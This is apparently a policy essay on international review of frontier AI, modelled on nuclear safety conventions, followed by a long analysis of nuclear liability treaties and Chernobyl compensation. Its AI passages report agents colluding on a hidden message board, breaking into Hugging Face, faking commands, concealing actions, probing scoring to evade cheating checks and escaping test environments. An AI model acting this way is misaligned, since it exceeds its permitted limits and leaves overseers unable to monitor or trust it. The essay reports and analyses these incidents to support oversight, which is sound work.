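Articles 7 and 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety would be easy to adapt to frontier AI. Reviewers would ask whether a country has laws and inspections for it, and whether the country's regulator is separate from any body that promotes the industry and has enough authority, staff and money.

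The United States would struggle to answer foreign reviewers' questions. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date, so reviewers could not assess it. The American testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department. The Associated Press story *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) says the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar weakness before Fukushima, when it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The EU would face questions too, because its AI Office is also meant to encourage AI development in Europe.

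### Joint tests by government institutes

The institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

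In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, on public tests of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the teams recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. These settings can change a score, so two institutes may disagree about a model only because they configured it differently. A later exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every network member except the United States as a participant. Another exercise tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, according to the Australian government's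 *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping logs. This is useful groundwork, much as the IAEA's safety standards are for its missions. But the institutes have mainly compared their methods and do not jointly judge whether a developer is safe. China, the other leading AI power, is not a member.

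Access to the models is the larger limit on outside review. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. On the day of the release, METR, the private American nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, published a summary of its own pre-release tests of Opus 5.5, so it had apparently seen the model before the British government could.

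Reviewers can also cause accidents. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. It then resumed most of its work around the end of September.

### What companies disclose and to whom

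The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under their Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies can volunteer to fill in a questionnaire on matters such as risk assessment and security, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The published answers resemble a national report under the nuclear treaty, but no other party has a duty to review them and ask questions, and nobody checks them against a company's records.

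Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Like WANO, the Forum brings together companies in the same industry and keeps what they share confidential. WANO also sends reviewers into its members' plants, whereas the Forum's agreement covers only information that members choose to share.

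The White House accord of September 2026 promises more. In December the six signatories agreed to set up safety teams and appoint outside auditors by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date they are to announce a plan for technical controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

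A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The audit's value will depend on who chooses the questions and what the auditor may see and publish, which the deadlines don't settle. A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives would require security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). Accreditation would at least limit a company's freedom to choose a lenient auditor.

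### The METR and Redwood investigation

The closest thing so far to an OSART mission at an AI company is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

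OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms. The investigators stated at the start of the report that, apart from the cuts they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

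OpenAI had disclosed that its agents used a secret message board, but the investigators learned a good deal that the company had not published. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and found that some 700 agents had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the group could learn from the result.

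The findings also corrected early accounts that described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answer to any task. They sought information about the scoring in case an automated scorer read the record of their actions and rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on such a check. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied contained commands the agents had faked, although all the cases the investigators found were small trials.

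The investigators could not examine large parts of the incident. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not rerun it to see whether it would behave the same way. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. Their review did not cover the message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, or the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs.

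The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These assistants overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not notice the assistants lying but were not confident that they would have detected it.

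Critics focused on the terms of the investigation. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the small team and narrow date range. Another argued that a report the company can edit does not count as independent, since investigators who displease the company may not be invited again. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask whether the company had withheld information and why it had supplied data for such a limited period. The investigators wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected their judgement in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

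In OpenAI's defence, it had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. The findings were embarrassing to OpenAI, so its editing probably did not soften them much. The restrictions did more damage by excluding some questions. Readers learned how the agents behaved, but much less about why OpenAI had failed to stop them, which is what a government would most need to know.

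### Proposals for standing investigations

METR published a more ambitious plan the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log every case of an agent acting against its developer's or user's intentions, and outside researchers would lead or closely check investigations of the worst cases. The researchers would try to establish what happened and look for the cause in training. They would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower findings published sooner.

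At OpenAI, the investigators had access to records and spoke with nine researchers, but they did not have access to the main model or its training data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators use extensive data on accidents and near misses to find root causes.

METR's plan still needs the company's consent. Arnold and Llerena, the legal researchers who criticised the reporting laws, want a federal body modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can compel evidence. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, their proposal includes clear triggers for opening a case, legal protection for some confidential information, and a single agency in charge to avoid overlapping investigations. The federal body could also bring in experts such as METR.

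Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI companies should not evaluate themselves, and that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, though it could not tell whose agents were responsible.

### One review cycle for frontier AI

These pieces could fit into a yearly cycle along the lines of the Vienna meetings. One version would run as follows:

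1. In the first month, each state reports on its AI laws, the powers and staff of its regulator, and serious incidents and near misses since the last report. A state with frontier developers attaches a report from each company, which could build on its answers to the OECD questionnaire.
2. Over the next four months, teams from other countries' institutes and independent evaluators spend about three weeks at each developer. They test its monitoring and containment, interview staff and choose for themselves which incident records to read.
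3. All parties then send written questions, including those without a frontier developer. The regulator and the companies answer together, as French officials and EDF do for nuclear power.
4. In the ninth month, the parties meet behind closed doors and agree on recommendations for each country. The country under review may correct errors and publish a reply, but cannot block a finding.
5. A month later, the parties publish the reports, the recommendations for each country and company, and the progress made on earlier ones.

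The visits could reveal problems that a paper review would miss. A written report from OpenAI in June 2026 would probably have passed review, as Japan's did in 2010. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found new weaknesses, but METR didn't publish the results until October. It had published a similar test of Anthropic's monitoring in March.

Access to confidential information would vary by audience. The company would keep the model's weights. The visiting team would see raw records, relevant details of training and unrepaired weaknesses. Governments would receive the team's findings without the details that could help an attacker, and the public would receive a shorter version that marked every cut and stated whether it affected the conclusions. METR's report already carries such a statement. The team would decide on the cuts after hearing from the company,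 because critics most distrusted OpenAI's power to make them.

Publishing progress on recommendations matters because a warning alone may change little. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It recorded 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they escaped from test environments. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

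### Secrets, rivals and speed

Companies would object first to the risk to their trade secrets. The private version of METR's report contained more than a hundred raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let METR publish only thirty. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained the main model. The investigators paraphrased other passages and could still support their conclusions. UK AISI notes that Canada's institute recommends a similar compromise for test results, in which evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model. The visiting teams would also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

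National security is harder to accommodate. If the US government will not let a British institute test a model before its release, it is unlikely to admit Chinese experts to OpenAI. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) replies that even enemies have exchanged technical information. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged missile data every six months under a 1987 treaty. The paper also argues that developers can share safety-testing methods without revealing how they make models more capable. This separation works for test methods, and probably for containment and monitoring, but less well for METR's root-cause investigations, because a model's training explains both its misbehaviour and its abilities. An international team might therefore review how a company confines its agents and leave questions about training to a national investigator.

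A similar review for AI would also have few peers, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. The nuclear treaty has enough countries with reactors to spread them across several groups. States without leading AI developers could still ask questions, and several already have institutes that have tested models. But admitting these states would not ensure that they take part, since nearly all the parties that asked no written questions at the last nuclear review had no nuclear power plants.

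WANO-style peer review is awkward for AI developers because they compete directly, and few would welcome a rival's engineers. An independent evaluator avoids this problem. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report accepted METR as a common reviewer, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates agents' misconduct on the same two scales, one for how far they overstepped their limits and one for how much they concealed. With common scales, reviewers can compare companies that would not inspect each other. But the system then depends on a very small number of organisations that rely on the companies for access.

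A three-year review cycle would be too slow for frontier AI. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol less than three weeks later. Reviews could instead cover a country's laws every few years, a company's practice every year and models before each major release. Reviewers have already worked faster than the nuclear treaty requires. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August risk reports within about three months of each, and Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report*, expected a second round of METR's tests at AI companies within a few months of the first.

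Faster reviews would not help if models became harder to examine. The Hugging Face investigators depended on reading the agents' written reasoning. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable", and Blumenthal cites safety researchers who warned that technical changes in the model could make similar investigations harder. Reviewers would therefore need to check before each release whether they could still investigate the model after an accident.

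## How the Paris and Vienna conventions assign liability

Warnings and safety reviews don't settle who pays for the damage if an accident still happens. Governments had answered much of that question long before Chernobyl. Congress passed a liability law for American reactors in 1957, and treaties with a similar structure followed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963.

### The Price-Anderson Act

When commercial nuclear power began, the common view in Washington was that utilities and reactor suppliers would need a limit on their liability for accidents. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the two layers of cover that the act relies on to make sure victims can collect money up to that limit.

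For the lower layer, the owner of a nuclear plant must buy the largest liability policy available, currently $500 million per site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of about 60 insurance companies, sells these policies. About half of the pool's capacity comes from abroad, according to *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

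Congress later added an upper layer that all the operators fund together. They pay into it only if an accident causes more than $500 million of damage. The owner of every reactor of at least 100 megawatts must then pay an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the maximum is about $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge can bring the total for one accident, including the lower layer, to about $16.3 billion. Because an owner with a perfect record pays as much per reactor as the owner whose plant failed, each company has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

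The act protects owners from a sudden bill by limiting their payments into the upper layer to $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion from the whole industry. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damage exceeded both layers, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the act does not name a source for the money. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the largest American test so far, cost the insurers about $71 million and never reached the upper layer.

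The 100-megawatt threshold has an odd result for small reactors. NuScale Power has submitted a design to the regulator for a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. The plant would generate more than 400 megawatts but stay out of the upper layer. One policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

### Six rules in both treaties

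Western European governments wrote the Paris Convention within the organisation that became the OECD. The Vienna Convention came out of the IAEA and is open to countries worldwide. The two share the same core rules. The IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a commentary by the agency's expert group on liability, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) explain why governments chose each rule. The articles cited below come from the revised Paris Convention, as printed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005).

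Both conventions impose strict liability. The operator, the company or person that the authorities have designated as running a nuclear installation, must pay for nuclear damage even if nobody was careless. Victims need only prove that the accident caused their loss. Governments reasoned that anyone who takes on an unusually dangerous activity should be responsible for its risks, and that outsiders would find it very hard to prove negligence inside a reactor.

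The main exception is war. Article 9 of the Paris Convention exempts the operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, and the Vienna Convention has the same exception. If shelling caused a radioactive release at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, people harmed in neighbouring countries would probably have no claim against the Ukrainian operator. Germany and Austria reserved the right to keep operators liable for such damage, but only for accidents on their own territory.

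**Channelling.** All legal liability falls on the operator, and victims cannot sue the company that designed the reactor, supplied a valve or serviced the pumps. One reason is that claims move faster when victims and courts do not have to work out which of many companies was at fault. The other is that the few insurers willing to cover nuclear risks can concentrate their capacity on one policy. If every supplier could be sued, each would need its own policy against the same accident, and insurers would have to divide their capacity among those policies.

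The United States achieves a similar result through economic channelling, because state laws there forbid legal channelling. A court may still find a supplier legally liable, but the compensation comes from the operator's cover.

The original Paris Convention capped what an operator could owe. The IAEA's commentary defends limits on the ground that the worst accident could cost more than any insurer would cover, so operators could not get the financial security they need. Critics of the US Price-Anderson Act call its cap an unjustified subsidy because the industry does not have to insure against the full cost of a major accident. According to the World Nuclear Association, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this benefit probably comes to less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from new American plants.

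The trade body also reports that insurers have suggested they could sell a further $10 billion to $15 billion of cover against catastrophic accidents for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which weakens the original case for low caps. In return, the insurers would want a tighter definition of damage, and they would not cover injury claims for as long as thirty years.

Since 2022 the Paris Convention has required states to make operators liable for at least €700 million, and a state may set a higher limit or none. States may set lower amounts for less dangerous installations, but not below €70 million. Operators have unlimited liability in Germany and Switzerland, and also in Japan, which belongs to neither convention. The United Kingdom is raising its operators' liability in steps to €1.2 billion in 2027.

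**Compulsory financial security.** The operator must hold insurance or another guarantee for the amount of its liability. Otherwise, an accident could bankrupt the operator and leave victims with a judgment but no money. If the insurance fails or falls short, article 10 requires the installation state to pay the difference, up to €700 million. An insurer must give the authorities two months' written notice before it cancels a policy, and the money can be used only to compensate for nuclear damage. Even when liability is unlimited, victims can collect nothing beyond the security except what the company owns. Germany requires security of €2.5 billion per plant.

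**Time limits for claims.** Under the revised Paris Convention, victims have thirty years from the accident to sue over death or injury and ten years for other losses. National law may also set a deadline of at least three years from when victims learn of the damage and who is liable. The original conventions generally allowed only ten years for all claims, which could exclude people whose cancer developed later. But insurers do not want to hold reserves for decades against claims they cannot estimate, and proving or disproving that radiation caused an illness gets harder with time.

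Only the courts of the state where the accident happened may hear claims, and that state must choose a single court for all of them. Courts in five countries, each awarding damages from the same limited sum, could not divide it fairly. The chosen court may not discriminate by nationality or residence. When its judgment becomes enforceable, the other states in the convention must enforce it once their own formalities are complete, and they may not reopen the merits.

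The World Nuclear Association describes this rule as convenient for victims because the court is close to the damage. That is true for the plant's neighbours, but a dairy farmer two countries away would have to travel far. The revised text helps by letting a government bring claims on behalf of residents who agree.

### What counts as damage, and how much money there is

The original conventions covered death, injury and property damage. Much of Chernobyl's cost to other countries came from other losses, such as keeping cows indoors or losing tourists. The revised conventions add the cost of restoring the environment, some lost income and the cost of reasonable preventive measures, to the extent that the court's national law allows. Farmers who followed official advice to keep their cows off the grass would now have a good case. Hotels would have a weaker one, because they would have to show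 that the environment was significantly impaired, and alarming news coverage would not be enough.

The cost of preventive measures can be claimed even if no radioactive material escapes, provided that the threat was grave and imminent. A near miss that led a neighbouring government to evacuate a town could therefore lead to claims, even though it might not have met the Early Notification Convention's threshold.

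Several of the sums are in special drawing rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.40 each in April 2026. The amounts come mainly from the treaty texts and WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a nuclear transport industry fact sheet. The dates and numbers of parties also come from the World Nuclear Association, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and, for the original Vienna Convention, Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

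| Treaty | In force | Parties | Money for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, original (1960) | 1968 | Replaced by the revised text | From the operator, no more than SDR 15 million, and no less than SDR 5 million |
| Paris Convention, revised (2004) | 1 January 2022 | 16 | From the operator, at least €700 million |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention (1963), revised (2004) | 1 January 2022 | 13 of the Paris parties | €700 million from the operator, €1.2 billion in all with the installation state's money, €1.5 billion in all with contributions from every party |
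| Vienna Convention, original (1963) | 1977 | 48 | From the operator, at least $5 million at its 1963 value in gold |
| Vienna Convention, revised (1997) | 2003 | 17 | At least SDR 300 million under national law |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) | 15 April 2015 | 12 | At least SDR 300 million under national law, plus an international fund |

The five million dollars in the original Vienna Convention are worth more than they appear because they equalled about 143,000 ounces of gold at the 1963 price of $35 an ounce, and that much gold would cost far more today. The sum is still small compared with the revised amounts, and it is only a minimum.

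Governments signed the changes to the Paris amounts in February 2004, but thirteen of them, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, waited until December 2021 to deposit their ratifications together. Until then, the three tiers of the Brussels convention totalled SDR 300 million, about a quarter of today's amount.

In the top Brussels tier, each party's share depends 35 per cent on the size of its economy and 65 per cent on the thermal power of its reactors. A country that runs many reactors therefore pays most, even for an accident elsewhere. American operators also pay for accidents at other operators' plants under Price-Anderson, but the Brussels money comes from taxpayers.

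The Convention on Supplementary Compensation extends the idea beyond Europe. Each party must make at least SDR 300 million available under its own law, and if that runs out, the parties contribute to a common fund. More than 90 per cent of the contributions are based on reactor capacity, at SDR 300 per megawatt of thermal power. Half of the fund is reserved for damage outside the installation state, so domestic victims cannot use up the whole fund before foreign victims reach court.

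So far the fund is small. The IAEA's commentary estimated that it could add about SDR 300 million if most countries joined. In July 2025 the NRC put the extra cover for an accident in the United States at about $57 million. The United Kingdom has since joined, effective 1 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026). To attract countries without reactors, the parties agreed on 13 January 2026 to stop charging them. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) puts the cost to the fund at about £4,000. The change takes effect only when all twelve parties ratify it.

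### The Joint Protocol and the countries outside it

Until 1992, nothing linked the Paris and Vienna conventions. If an accident in a country that belonged to one convention harmed people in a country that belonged to the other, the victims had no sure claim under either. The Joint Protocol, adopted in 1988 after Chernobyl, addressed this gap when it took effect in 1992. Each convention now also covers victims in countries that belong to the other, as long as both the country where the accident happens and the victims' country are parties to the protocol. Only the convention of the country where the nuclear installation is located applies to an accident.

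The protocol took effect in April 1992 and has 36 parties, 14 from the Paris Convention and 22 from the Vienna Convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Joint Protocol relating to the application of the Vienna Convention*. Some countries with large reactor fleets joined late: France in 2014, Switzerland in 2022, Belgium in 2024 and Spain in August 2025. The United Kingdom signed in 1988 but has not ratified it.

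France, Belgium and Switzerland joined the Joint Protocol, which links the two conventions, with a reservation. If a Vienna state caps its operators' liability, these three may limit what their own operators owe victims in that state to the amount it would pay their victims. Ukraine, for example, caps liability at SDR 150 million. The reservation encourages countries with low caps to raise them, but until they do, their own citizens receive less.

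The protocol's effect is clearest in the area that Chernobyl contaminated. Ukraine belongs to the Vienna Convention and the protocol, and Sweden to the Paris Convention and the protocol, so Swedish farmers could now claim in a Ukrainian court, within Ukraine's cap. They would have no such right against a Russian operator. Russia has belonged to the original Vienna Convention since 2005 but has not ratified the protocol, and that version of the convention covers only damage in Vienna states or on the high seas. Finland and Russia solved this between themselves with a 2014 agreement to apply the two conventions to each other.

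Many of the world's reactors are outside both older treaties. In April 2026 the Paris Convention covered about 92 working reactors and the Vienna Convention about 78. The United States, which has 94, belongs only to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, as do Canada, India and Japan. The drafters of that convention made an exception for American law, which could not meet the older treaties' requirement of legal channelling. But the convention has no link to the Joint Protocol, so an accident in the United States would give a victim in Germany no claim under any treaty. For years the United States promoted the newer convention and France promoted the Joint Protocol, while other governments waited to see which would prevail. The two countries issued a joint statement in August 2013 to end the dispute.

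China, South Korea and Pakistan have reactors but belong to none of these treaties. They have their own rules, and WNTI notes that Chinese and South Korean law follows similar principles. But according to the World Nuclear Association, the Chinese operator's liability was limited to 300 million yuan as of 2015, then about €44 million, with up to 800 million yuan more from the state. A victim in Japan or Vietnam would first have to establish which country's courts could hear the case and which law applied.

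### An accident that costs €5 billion

Suppose a reactor accident does €5 billion of damage. The plant's country belongs to the revised Paris and Brussels conventions and the Joint Protocol, and its law sets the operator's liability at the minimum of €700 million. The damage is €3 billion in that country, €1.5 billion in a party to the Vienna Convention that has also joined the protocol, and €500 million in a state that belongs to none of these treaties.

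*Who may claim.* Under article 2 of the Paris Convention, people in Paris states can claim, and so can people in Vienna states through the Joint Protocol. People in a state outside both conventions can claim if that state, like Luxembourg, has no nuclear installation. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary, such countries create no nuclear risk for others but need protection from the risk others create. If the state does have reactors, its residents can claim only if its own law offers equivalent benefits on the same principles, including strict and exclusive liability. The court hearing the case decides whether the law meets this test.

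Claimants in the Vienna state must sue in the one court that the installation state has chosen. The Vienna state's own courts cannot hear the claims, but its government may sue on its residents' behalf. If the operator has other property in a Paris state, the claimants can enforce the judgment there.

The first €700 million of compensation is for all victims covered by the Paris Convention. National law decides how to divide it fairly, and the simplest way is in proportion to losses. The other €800 million is public money under the Brussels convention, and article 2 reserves it for damage suffered in states that are party to it, plus some damage at sea.

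| Where the damage is | Loss | Share of the first €700 million | Share of the Brussels public money | Total | Part of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation state | €3 billion | €420 million | €800 million | €1,220 million | 41% |
| Vienna state | €1.5 billion | €210 million | None | €210 million | 14% |
| State outside every treaty | €500 million | €70 million | None | €70 million | 14% |
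| All three | €5 billion | €700 million | €800 million | €1,500 million | 30% |

Victims at home can therefore receive much more than victims abroad without any breach of the rule against discrimination by nationality. The court treats all claimants to each sum equally, but foreigners can claim from only one of the sums. A government may choose to be more generous, but it needs the other Brussels parties' consent to spend their money this way.

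Small changes in membership would alter the result. After an accident in Greece, Portugal or Türkiye, which belong to the Paris Convention but not the Brussels one, the treaties would guarantee only €700 million, and everyone they covered would receive 14 per cent. If the accident were in France and the Vienna state were Ukraine, the French reservation could cut the Ukrainians' €210 million to about €185 million, at the exchange rate in the IAEA's commentary. After an accident in the United Kingdom, which is outside the protocol, victims in a Vienna state with reactors would have to rely on the test of equivalent benefits.

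Victims of an accident in Germany could recover more. The required security of €2.5 billion would pay half of every loss if the court divided it proportionally. However, the Paris Convention lets a state apply different conditions to money above €700 million, so foreign victims might not receive an equal share of that money.

In the basic example, €3.5 billion remains unpaid, and no treaty obliges the installation state to cover it. The World Nuclear Association argues that governments tacitly accept that they will pay whatever the treaties do not, as they do after other disasters. A government has good political reasons to do that for its own voters, but fewer for people across the border. Article 16bis of the Paris Convention leaves states' rights under general international law untouched, so the Vienna state could still invoke the no-harm rule. It would then have to show that the other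 state had failed to take due care, whereas strict liability was meant to spare victims from having to prove fault.

### Negligent suppliers

Channelling gives a supplier less reason to be careful than the maker of a car or a lift has, and its defenders have to justify this. Suppose that an accident began with a defective valve, and that the manufacturer had ignored its own test results. Victims cannot sue the manufacturer. Under article 6, the operator can recover money from others only if a contract expressly provides for it or if an individual acted with intent to cause nuclear damage. Gross negligence is not enough, so the manufacturer may pay nothing towards an accident that it caused.

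India's parliament acted on this concern in a 2010 liability law that let operators recover money from suppliers even without a contract that allowed it. The World Nuclear Association considers that clause contrary to the international conventions. India repealed it in December 2025, and operators can now recover money from suppliers only under a written contract or in cases of intent.

The association replies that a reactor differs from a car because the operator takes part in building the plant for four or five years and monitors every detail once it runs, so in practice it shares responsibility for whatever the supplier delivered. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary similarly describes operators as best placed to ensure safety. An operator that knows it will pay for damage caused by a bad valve has a strong reason to inspect valves, and it can ask for a right of recourse when it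 signs the contract. Victims get compensation without waiting for engineers to determine whose part failed.

The last point is convincing, but it explains only whom the victims should sue, not why an operator that has paid them should be unable to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. The answer to that depends on the operator's contract with the manufacturer, and a utility may have little power to insist on a clause allowing recovery when few companies build reactors. The association also represents an industry that includes the suppliers.

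American practice suggests that governments can keep some pressure on suppliers without giving up channelling. The Department of Energy covers the entire liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites, but it can fine them for safety violations. Employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules can also face criminal penalties. American suppliers must also pay the country's contribution to the supplementary compensation fund, which the department estimates at up to about $150 million. As of February 2025, the department was still working out how to divide the cost among them.

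## What victims received after Chernobyl and Fukushima

No court has applied the nuclear liability treaties to a reactor accident. *The development of international civil liability legal regime for nuclear damage* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the United States belonged to none of them at the time of Three Mile Island, the Soviet Union to none at the time of Chernobyl, and Japan to none at the time of Fukushima. What victims received depended on their own governments and, after Fukushima, on Japanese law.

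### What governments paid at home after Chernobyl

West Germany's Atomic Energy Act already promised compensation for damage from a foreign reactor if the victim could not obtain it from whoever was responsible, up to a total of DM 1 billion. Only Switzerland had anything comparable, according to *Haftungsproblematik bei Reaktorunfällen* (Bundesregierung, 1986), the federal government's written answer to questions from the Greens in parliament. By 16 June 1986, seven weeks after the fallout arrived, the authorities had received 30,392 applications and paid out DM 38.7 million.

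The West German government compensated farm losses but expected no valid health claims, since nobody in the country had fallen ill. Anyone who later developed cancer would have to prove that Chernobyl had caused it. The government refused to reverse the burden of proof because it thought this would amount to general accident insurance.

Germany had paid about €238 million by 2010 (The Local, *Germany still paying for Chernobyl fallout*, 2010). Hunters receive payments because they cannot sell game with more than 600 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, and these payments rose from DM 10,000 in 1998 to €104,000 in 2007 and €424,650 in 2009. The federal budget still set aside €330,000 for Chernobyl claims in 2022 (*HA 2022 Entwurf Kapitel 1605 Nukleare Sicherheit und Strahlenschutz*, 2022). Routine tests between 2020 and 2023 found up to about 1,200 becquerels per kilogram in wild boar, according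 to the environment ministry's brochure *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (BMUKN, 2026). Bavarian hunters can still apply for compensation (BayernPortal, *Game meat; application for compensation payment*).

In the United Kingdom, sheep on upland pasture were the main problem. Farmers in restricted areas had to have their animals checked before sale. Inspectors marked any sheep above the caesium limit with paint, and the farmer could not send it for slaughter until its level had fallen. The parliamentary record, Hansard (1996), lists direct costs of about £13 million for compensation to sheep farmers and environmental monitoring projects, plus £33 million over ten years for a national radiation monitoring network. Welsh farmers alone had received more than £8.9 million by April 1998 (Brady, 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*). The restrictions at first covered 4,100 square kilometres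 of Wales. The authorities lifted the last British ones in June 2012, 26 years after Chernobyl.

Sweden and Norway reduced their losses partly by allowing more radioactivity in reindeer meat. Norway raised its limit to 6,000 becquerels per kilogram in November 1986, arguing that most Norwegians eat very little reindeer. Sweden raised its limit from 300 to 1,500 in 1987. Herders could then sell more of their animals, but Sami families, who eat far more of the meat, needed separate dietary advice. Norway also paid farmers to give sheep clean feed before slaughter. Even with the higher Swedish limit, 2,700 carcasses failed the test seven years after the accident, and the government paid the herders again (The Independent's *Damaged deer*).

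A right to compensation could depend on whether a government had banned a product or only advised people against it. Switzerland's only outright ban after Chernobyl was on fishing in Lake Lugano, according to a speaker in the parliamentary debate *Katastrophe von Tschernobyl. Abgeltung von Schäden* (1987). The ban affected 31 professional fishermen, five of them full-time, who clearly had a right to compensation under the Swiss nuclear liability law. Parliament was debating a special decree for the other losses.

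Food exporters in Eastern Europe were worse off. The European Community banned imports of their fresh produce, as Malone notes. The West German law did not help them, because it covered only damage within West Germany.

### The claims that no state brought

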